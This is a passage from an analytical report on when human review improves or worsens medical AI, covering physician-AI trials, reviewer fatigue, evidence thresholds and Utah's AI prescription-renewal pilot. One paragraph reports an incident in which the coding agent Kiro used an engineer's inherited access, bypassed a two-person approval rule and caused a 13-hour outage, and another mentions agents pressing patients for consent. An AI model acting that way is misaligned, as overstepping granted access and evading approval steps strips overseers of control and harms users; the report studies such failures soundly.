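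In general, if a share *e* of outputs is wrong and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those, review reduces the number of errors only while the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides stays below *ce* ÷ (1 − *e*). With the same reviewer, who catches 60%, this limit falls quickly as the system improves:

| Dangerous errors in 10,000 cases | Errors the reviewer removes | Wrong overrides at which review stops helping |
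|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 6.7% |
| 200 | 120 | 1.2% |
| 20 | 12 | 0.12% |

A reviewer who wrongly overrides 1% of correct outputs is very useful with the weakest of these systems but harmful with the strongest, because the strongest makes fewer errors to correct and gives more correct answers that the reviewer can wrongly override.

This calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful, which is rarely true. If a wrong override only causes a needless phone call from a nurse, and that is a tenth as bad as a missed emergency, the limit for the system with 200 errors rises from 1.2% to about 12%. But a reviewer who cancels a correct emergency referral does the worst kind of harm. A clinic can avoid much of this harm by letting reviewers raise a patient's urgency on their own but requiring a second opinion to lower it, so that most wrong overrides are needless referrals.

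Chanda and colleagues published counts that allow the same calculation with real decisions. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those, so they caught 34%. But they ended with the wrong answer in 67 (10.4%) of the 644 decisions in which CORA was right, above the 4.8% limit for a reviewer who catches 34%. The physicians did much better with CORA than without it, but they still made 128 errors in total, compared with the 92 that CORA would have made alone.

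This comparison favours the AI in several ways. An exam question contains all the information needed to answer it, so the physicians couldn't learn more by examining a patient. The questions were public, and the model behind CORA may have seen some of them in training. The physicians were also answering questions rather than supervising a system. It is still a clear example of doctors' average accuracy improving with AI while their involvement makes the results less accurate than the AI alone.

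### Do physicians now make strong systems worse?

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an argument published in *JAMA* in August 2026 by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI already outperforms physicians at gathering information, diagnosis, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases, and that physicians who try to correct a stronger system will probably make its performance worse.

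Neal and Vinod Khosla's main evidence for the second claim is a 2024 analysis that combined 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone. The Khoslas attribute the worse results partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, which is strongest among highly trained experts. Neal Khosla is the chief executive of Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai and OpenAI, so both stand to gain if regulators accept the argument.

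Trials with physicians support a weaker version of the claim. In a randomised trial that *AI Consilium* summarises, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better than physicians without it, but took longer and didn't clearly beat GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues showed physicians the AI's opinion either before or after they had formed their own. Both groups did better than physicians using conventional resources, but again neither reliably beat the AI alone. These results show that a physician often adds nothing to a strong system on written cases, but they don't show that the physician does harm.

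The largest gap between AI and physicians comes from Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a program that coordinates several AI agents. It starts with a patient's initial complaint, then asks questions and orders tests until it decides it has enough information to give a diagnosis. A "gatekeeper" program answers its requests from the case record. In the study that *Science* published in October 2026, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult published cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 more ordinary emergency department cases, it scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. The tests it chose were estimated to cost one-third to one-half as much as the physicians'.

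An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), reported up to 85.5% accuracy on the difficult cases. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the physicians, who scored 20%, had no access to textbooks or colleagues. The new study let physicians use reference materials, and they scored higher, but a gap of 47 points remained. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or teams usually handle such cases, but the physicians in the study were generalists working alone. The coordination does not explain most of the result, because GPT-5 with a short prompt diagnosed 78.9% of the difficult cases.

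The MAI-DxO study cannot settle the argument about supervision, because it compared the system with physicians working separately, and no physician reviewed the system's diagnoses. The study is strong evidence that AI can now diagnose better than generalists from a case record, but the claim that a reviewer would make the system worse still rests on the 106 experiments and a few trials with older models.

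Critics also object that simulated cases leave out much of medical care. The gatekeeper, like many simulated patients, answers more clearly than a real patient would. Newer evidence partly weakens this objection. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reported that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments that included real emergency department cases from a Boston hospital, at several points between triage and admission. But those patients had already been treated, and the model still relied on what staff had recorded about them.

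The case for human review remains strong where the reviewer knows something the system doesn't. The *JAMA* article compares medicine to chess, in which computers playing alone had surpassed the best teams of people and computers by 2017. But in chess the person and the computer see the same board. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data a clinician has, such as how patients answer questions or how they walk. A reviewer who has seen the patient, or who has a record the system lacks, can correct errors the system had no means of avoiding, while one who reads the same text or image as a stronger system can contribute only weaker judgement. This would explain why Hart was right to overrule the sepsis alert and why CORA's users would have done better to accept its answers.

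Accountability is a separate reason to keep a person involved, regardless of who is more accurate. A harmed patient needs someone to explain what happened, put it right and answer for it in court, and software can't do that. A hospital can take responsibility without having a physician sign every output, by deciding which patients a system may treat, monitoring the results and stopping the system if they get worse. If a physician has no realistic chance of finding an error, requiring their signature shifts the blame to them without protecting the patient.

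The *JAMA* article acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated exams, that physicians still did as well or better in a few recent studies, including some on cases with atypical features, and that models can behave unpredictably in adversarial tests. Its argument is most convincing for a narrow task such as choosing a diagnosis from a complete record. It is much weaker for an agent that phones patients or files requests, because agents tested on such tasks still skip steps and press people for consent, and a nurse can recognise those failures without being better than the agent at diagnosis.

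### Fatigue and lost skill

Experiments that last an hour or two probably overestimate what reviewers catch after months on the job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI weakens the abilities needed to supervise it. One cause is approval fatigue, in which people who have to confirm one action after another stop paying attention to what they are confirming. Most of the evidence on this comes from software developers who supervise coding agents, but a physician asked to approve hundreds of mostly correct outputs works under the same conditions.

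A modest loss of attention can make review do more harm than good. In the example with 200 dangerous errors, a tired reviewer who catches 40% of them instead of 60% removes only 80. At the same 1% rate of wrong overrides, the reviewer also adds 98 new errors.

False alarms also take up attention. An intensive care nurse in California told Scientific American that, by his estimate, about half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy requires staff to evaluate every alert, which takes nurses away from patients they already know are at high risk. His figure is an impression, but an even larger share of the alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis tool were false.

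Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 reported incidents in which AI agents failed the people who used or encountered them. In some, supervision had lapsed while the system was still performing well. In others, an approval step existed but didn't work. Amazon's coding agent Kiro, for instance, inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took an online service down for about 13 hours. The study includes only incidents that became public, so it can't show how often this happens. The incidents show that instructing an agent to wait for approval may not be enough, so software has to enforce the step by withholding the agent's permission to act.

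Supervisors can also gradually lose the skill they need to catch errors. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails. The clearest medical example comes from colonoscopy, where eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* reported a decline in performance among doctors in Poland. This evidence is only suggestive, because a decline over time can have other causes, such as a heavier workload. Trainees may be at greater risk, because someone who learns a task with AI may never acquire the skill needed to check its work.

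Reviewers who lose skill catch fewer errors, and staff may be unable to take over when the system fails or the hospital withdraws it. If a system is already more accurate than the people checking it, the need for staff who can take over is the stronger reason to keep those people in practice.

### Designs that keep reviewers alert

The best evidence for a remedy comes from a randomised trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. To set their expectations, half of the physicians were also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. The same half saw a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models of different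 families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

That is a worthwhile gain, perhaps about half the size of the loss that faulty advice caused among physicians in the trial in Pakistan, although the two trials used different models. The physicians received both aids together, so it is unclear which one helped. The traffic light also depends on other models detecting the error. They may easily detect a planted error but have much more trouble with one that language models tend to share. In that case, a green light could make the reviewer more trusting.

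Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses before important decisions, rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and having them keep practising the underlying task. They base these suggestions on research into automation and attention but don't test them. Asking reviewers to form their own opinion before they see the AI's should also reduce its influence on them, but this takes up most of the time the system was meant to save. Even when reviewers worked in this order in the trial by Everett and colleagues, they didn't reliably outperform the AI alone.

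When a supervisor reviews an AI's work may matter as much as whether the supervisor stays attentive. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* reports simulated consultations in which researchers intervened at the points where the AI doctor's reasoning was easiest to change. Correct interventions raised diagnostic accuracy by up to 40%, and wrong ones lowered it by up to 6%. The conversations were based on exam questions, so the figures won't carry over to a clinic, but they fit the earlier finding that a check should come before the error an agent can't recover from.

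A clinic can also measure its own reviewers' accuracy. Airport security staff see occasional images of fake weapons among real luggage, and a clinic could similarly put known faulty outputs into the review queue, with software that blocks them from reaching patients. The clinic should plant the types of error found in the system's own failure profile, since a reviewer who catches wrong doses may still overlook a question the system failed to ask. If the clinic planted 100 errors and reviewers caught 60, the true catch rate would probably lie between 50% and 70%. A second clinician could then examine a sample of the reviewers' overrides to estimate how many were wrong. The clinic needs both estimates to calculate the effect of review.

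Utah's prescription pilot records how often reviewers agree with the system, but that rate can't replace such a test. A reviewer may approve 99% of outputs because the system is excellent or because the reviewer has stopped reading them.

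## How much evidence from real clinics justifies reducing supervision?

The usual argument for checking a system less is that reviewers have found no harmful errors in its work with real patients, so they can audit a sample of its outputs instead of approving every one. The strength of this argument depends first on how many patients the system has handled.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system makes a harmful error with probability *p* in each case, independently of the other cases. The chance that it makes none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 95% confidence, the true error rate after *n* cases without a harmful error is no higher than about 3/*n*.

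| Cases with no harmful error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 333 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But a clinic that stops reviewing after 250 clean cases and then sends 1,000 patients a month through the system could be harming 12 of them a month, a rate consistent with its test results.

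The rule assumes that reviewers would have noticed any harmful error. If they catch only 60% of errors, the limit rises from 3/*n* to 5/*n*, which is 2% after 250 cases. The rule also applies only to patients like those in the test. If ten of the 250 patients took blood thinners and reviewers found no harmful errors among them, the error rate for such patients could still be as high as 26%.

A clinic can also choose the highest error rate it will accept and use the rule to work out how many clean cases it needs. It might accept one needless skin irritation in 100 patients, which takes 300 clean cases to show, but only one serious bleed in 10,000, which takes 30,000. If one error occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the clinic would need about 470 cases to show the one-in-100 rate.

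### One hundred patients in Boston

In the Boston study of AMIE, Google's history-taking system, a physician watched each of the 100 chats and could stop it on any of four grounds, but never did. Brodeur and colleagues ran the study from April to November 2025 and published it in March 2026.

AMIE's developers had tested it in simulated consultations with patient actors, but those tests had not validated it for psychiatric concerns, so the clinic excluded patients whose main complaint was mental health. The team then tried the system on ten patients and paused recruitment while staff read every transcript and checked that the supervision worked. They made no changes and continued with the remaining 90 patients.

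Of the 114 patients who started a chat, two turned out to have a concern the study was meant to exclude, one about pregnancy and one about mental health, because the reason on their booking differed from what they wanted to discuss. A physician was watching when this happened. A service without one would need software that recognises such patients and hands the conversation over.

By the rule of three, if 100 chats pass without a stop, up to 3% of such chats might still need one. The real limit is higher, because replies became slow after 50 chats and Brodeur and colleagues replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected the change to make little difference, but if we treat the two versions as separate systems, each has only about 50 chats without a stop and a limit of about 6%.

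The supervisors also spoke up three times without stopping a chat. One asked a patient about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and there was none. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE after it mistook a past operation for a future one. A clinic considering removing the supervisor should give these three events more weight than the fact that no chat was stopped, because without a supervisor nobody would have made these remarks. Three such events in 100 chats could mean a true rate of nearly 8%.

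The study offers no evidence about emergencies. Clinic staff had already screened them out, and none of the patients went on to need emergency care, so there were no relevant cases and the rule gives no limit. The patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have discouraged them from challenging the system, and they were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients.

Without the live supervisor, the next safeguard would be the clinician who reads AMIE's summary before the appointment. But in 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians completed, they reported having no chance to read it. A reasonable next step would be to keep the same kinds of patients and have a physician read each transcript soon after the chat, with a way to reach the patient the same day. The results don't support removing the physician, and Brodeur and colleagues call for larger trials with close human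 involvement.

### Utah's stages

Utah's prescription pilot has a written plan for loosening supervision. Physicians approve Doctronic's first renewals before release, review the next 1,000 afterwards, and then check a monthly sample. Legion's pilot uses the same numbers, and Nolla's follows the same pattern with smaller numbers. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes the stages for Nolla, whose system prescribes eight acne creams and gels.

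| Pilot | Approval before release | Review of every case afterwards | Limit after a clean first stage | Limit after two clean stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic (renewals) | 250 | 1,000 | 1.2% | 0.24% |
| Legion (psychiatric renewals) | 250 | 1,000 | 1.2% | 0.24% |
| Nolla (acne) | 100 | 400 | 3% | 0.6% |

Nolla's limits are looser, but a higher error rate does less harm because the usual side effects of its products are redness, dryness and peeling.

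Sources disagree about what the 250 in Doctronic's review requirement counts. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The agreement signed by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) both specify the first 250 patients, with no mention of classes. The approved list sorts its medicines into at least nine classes, from eye drops to antidepressants. If 250 patients were spread evenly over nine classes, each class would have about 28 patients, and even if reviewers found no errors, an error rate of about 10% would remain plausible in any one class. Counting by class would require more than 2,000 approved renewals before every class moved to reduced supervision, but it would provide much better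 evidence about the dangerous classes.

The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the system but sets no pass mark. For Legion, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires agreement above 98% in the first stage and above 99% in the second. The first-stage threshold allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. This test is useful but imperfect, since a system with a long-run disagreement rate of 3% would pass it about one time in eight.

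### The pilot's results

Doctronic's figures for the first five months came out in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before renewing the rest. They judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

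In 1,000 requests, that makes about 87 needless escalations and about 65 renewals that the physician would have held back. The state welcomed the needless escalations as appropriate in a new system, and each one takes only a few minutes of a physician's time. The 65 renewals matter more because, in the second stage, they would go to the pharmacy before anyone reviewed them. Most may be harmless, since a missing blood test often turns out to be normal once it is done. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that the disagreements it had seen carried no risk, a minor risk or a minor-to-moderate one.

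An agreement rate of 91% would fall well short of Legion's first threshold. Reviewers turn down about one renewal in 11, so they are evidently reading at least some of them. This is reassuring about the supervision, but it is also a reason to keep it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals.

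Later figures are harder to interpret. In October 2026 the public radio station KUER published data obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports the main results. Between January and September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. The earlier report's figure was 72%, perhaps because it left out requests that failed before any clinical decision, for example over a patient's identity. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern.

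Nobody has published how many renewals those 13 came from. The rate would be 0.6% if the reviewers had examined all 2,317 requests, and more than 2% if they examined only the renewals that the AI completed. Because the count isn't zero, the rule of three no longer applies, and the state needs to know how serious the 13 were. The company has publicly claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing its figures for the state.

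The pilot is also too small to rule out rare harm. At about 257 requests a month, it would need almost ten years to collect the 30,000 cases without a serious error that would support a claim of at most one such error in 10,000. Any decision to loosen supervision must therefore rest partly on other evidence, such as tests on simulated patients with known warning signs, and on a list of medicines for which an error does little harm. The state could loosen supervision of renewals for vitamin D and antihistamines, both of which are on Doctronic's list, long before it did so for blood thinners.

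### The medical board's objection

In a letter dated 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which asked the state to suspend the pilot at once. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision that requires reassessing the dose, side effects and interactions. The board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that patients' circumstances have often changed after six months. "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now," he said.

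The state refused the next day. Two officials pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They offered to go through the data with the board. Their reply defends the first stage well but doesn't address the board's main worry, which was about renewals without that physician review.

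Two weeks later the state partly accepted the critics' argument. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full health record. The system checks a national database of dispensed prescriptions, which doesn't reliably show kidney function, blood pressure, a new diagnosis or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a drug. The Office accepted that this information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. Even so, it recommended that Doctronic only encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and note why they decline.

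The Office had a serious argument for this. Ordinary renewals are often no better informed, because clinicians covering for a colleague approve them from a queue with little review of recent tests. Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. Strict rules would shut out patients who have no regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. Running out of tablets can harm those patients, and researchers have linked missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. A fair test would compare the system with the care patients would otherwise get, including cases where they would get none.

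But the Office also relied on a physician's review of every renewal in the first stage, and the pilot is designed to end that review. It also reasoned that the approved list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum calls for current laboratory results before Doctronic renews apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all reduce clotting, and for a blood test soon after the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure tablet. As researchers wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, in a passage quoted by Nonalgorithmic, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Even if a system asks about test results, it can't notice one that the patient has forgotten or never heard about.

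The memorandum's other proposals match supervision to particular failures. The Office wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. Before renewing a blood thinner, the system would have to ask about bruising, black stools, new painkillers and planned operations, and a "yes" to any of these would send the case to a physician. The first refill would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90. These rules would make the mistake with apixaban and a recent stomach bleed, described at the start of this report, less likely and would shorten it if it happened.

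The state has kept the pilot going but dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay. The agreement ran for 12 months from 24 October 2025 and allowed one extension of up to a year. Nonalgorithmic described the service as still open on 19 November 2026, so the state has probably extended the agreement. There seems to be no public announcement that the second stage has begun. There is also no good evidence yet that patients benefit. The state scheduled most of those measurements for the later stages, so it will have to loosen supervision before it can make them.

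The newer pilots reflect some lessons from earlier ones. Nolla met the licensing board before starting, and the board chose a physician to oversee the reviews. August AI, which also renews prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which plans pelvic floor exercises, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. Requiring approval is safer than reducing oversight automatically after a set number of patients. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state has also brought in outside evaluators.

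### Eye screening, where AI already works alone

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina and decides, without a doctor, whether the patient should see an eye specialist. It was the first autonomous diagnostic system the agency authorised in any field of medicine.

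The evidence came from a trial by Michael Abràmoff and colleagues, who enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff took the photographs, and an independent reading centre judged the same patients' eyes from more detailed images. The program detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 91% of the others. Both figures exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set in advance.

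The program missed about one diseased patient in eight, a rate much higher than any error limit in the table of Utah's pilots. If 100 of 1,000 people screened had the disease, the program would miss about 13 of them and send about 80 healthy people to a specialist. Regulators could still accept it without a reviewer because of the role it plays. The disease usually develops over years, and patients with a clear result are tested again in 12 months. Patients with a positive result see a specialist, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment. People who already have symptoms or a diagnosis of serious eye disease are outside the operating domain. Many patients would otherwise not be checked at all, and if none of the 1,000 were checked, all 100 cases would go undetected.

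The trial also used an expert reading of each patient's eyes to determine whether the program was right, so the researchers could count its misses directly. Utah's figures show only whether a physician with the same limited information agreed with the AI. A few hundred patients with a definite answer can be better evidence than several thousand renewals without one. A renewal pilot could get closer to a definite answer by having independent clinicians, with the full record in front of them, decide a random sample of requests before they see the AI's answer.

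A chat agent is much harder to test this way. The eye program answers one question about one kind of image, and its developer can freeze the software. AMIE can ask any question and get any reply, so a study of 100 or even 1,000 conversations will include few of the exchanges that matter most.

### When supervision should tighten again

Results from real patients are evidence about the version of the system that produced them. Doctronic's plan provides for feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, but its three stages are based on the number of patients, regardless of version. The second or third stage could therefore cover a version that no physician had reviewed. Mello warns of a related problem she calls scope creep, in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny that the first version received.

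Restarting the collection of evidence after every update would be strictest, but a product that changes monthly would never leave the first stage. It would take less work to run the old and new versions on the same stored requests and have physicians read only the cases where they differ, which might be 40 of 1,000. This works for a decision based on a record but, like shadow testing, much less well for an interview. The developer should also rerun the simulated hazards, since stored requests will contain few emergencies.

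The same caution applies to new groups of patients, such as those Doctronic may reach through its planned expansion to other states. A good record with people under 50 at a Boston clinic is little evidence of how a service will perform with older patients who take many medications. When a clinic admits a new group, it can require prior approval of outputs for that group alone until the service has a record with those patients.

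Gradual decline is harder to see than an update or a new group, so the clinic needs a trigger chosen beforehand. Suppose it audits 100 cases a month, normally finds a disagreement in 1% of them, and returns to prior approval whenever it finds four or more disagreements in a month. It will do so needlessly in about one month in 50. If the true rate rose to 5%, the trigger would go off in about three months out of four. A trigger of two or more would be more sensitive, but it would go off by chance in about one month in four, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. The certified mammogram program described earlier has a condition of this kind. The Doctronic agreement sets no figure that would send the pilot back a stage, so although the state can cancel or change the pilot at any time, it would have to decide under pressure what counts as bad enough.

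Serious failures need a review even if the monthly count looks normal. Hospitals hold regular morbidity and mortality meetings, where clinicians present a death or complication and trace its causes to find what to change, without assigning blame. Mui and colleagues propose the same practice for clinical AI. For each of the 13 Utah renewals that worried both reviewers, participants would ask what information the system had, at which step it went wrong, who noticed, and whether a check at that step would have prevented the error.

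When a program makes a mistake, every patient who uses the same version is exposed to the same flaw, whereas the lesson from a surgeon's mistake concerns that surgeon and perhaps the ward. The meeting to review an AI error should therefore start a search through past cases for others like it. Until the cause is known, the clinic should return to prior approval for the step or class of medicine involved. One bad renewal in 1,000 is weak evidence about the overall error rate, but it may reveal a fault that affects everyone on a particular drug.

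The meeting can cover only failures that somebody reports. The agreement requires Doctronic to tell the state about harm "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who bleeds after a wrong renewal will go to a hospital, whose staff may not know that an AI issued the prescription or that anyone is collecting such cases. The absence of serious incidents in the state's early update is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The agreement already requires patients to verify their identity, so Utah could strengthen this evidence by checking the hospital records of those who used the service.

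### Licensing AI like clinicians

These rules resemble those for doctors, who pass examinations, work under supervision, receive a licence, renew it and can lose it. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) criticises the state's approach, and TechTarget reports that Bressman wants a licensing framework with common standards for deciding when an AI system is ready to practise. He argues that medical standards arose to protect patients from unproven practitioners, and that software doing a clinician's work should meet similar standards.

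Utah has in effect already issued a temporary licence. Its agreement limits what the system may do, sets a period of supervised practice and lets the state withdraw permission. It lacks a standard examination, a pass mark and an examiner independent of the company. A licensing body could supply all three, so that each state and hospital need not invent its own. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, worries that staged pilots make human review intermittent instead of continuous. A licence that expired with each major update would partly address that concern.

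An AI system's licence should be narrower than a doctor's, because the system's skill at one task is a poor guide to its skill at others. It should name one role, one operating domain and one version, which would make it more like the FDA's authorisation of the eye program.

A licence also identifies who answers for a mistake. When a physician wrongly renews a medicine, the patient can complain about that physician by name to a medical board. With Doctronic, responsibility is spread over the developer, a contracted physician, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. Under those terms, the service creates no doctor–patient relationship, and damages are capped at $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater. The company carries malpractice insurance, and the state's agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but the terms could make it hard to do so. The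 May memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. A licensing body could make such protections a condition of practising, so that patients wouldn't have to depend on each state to check the terms.
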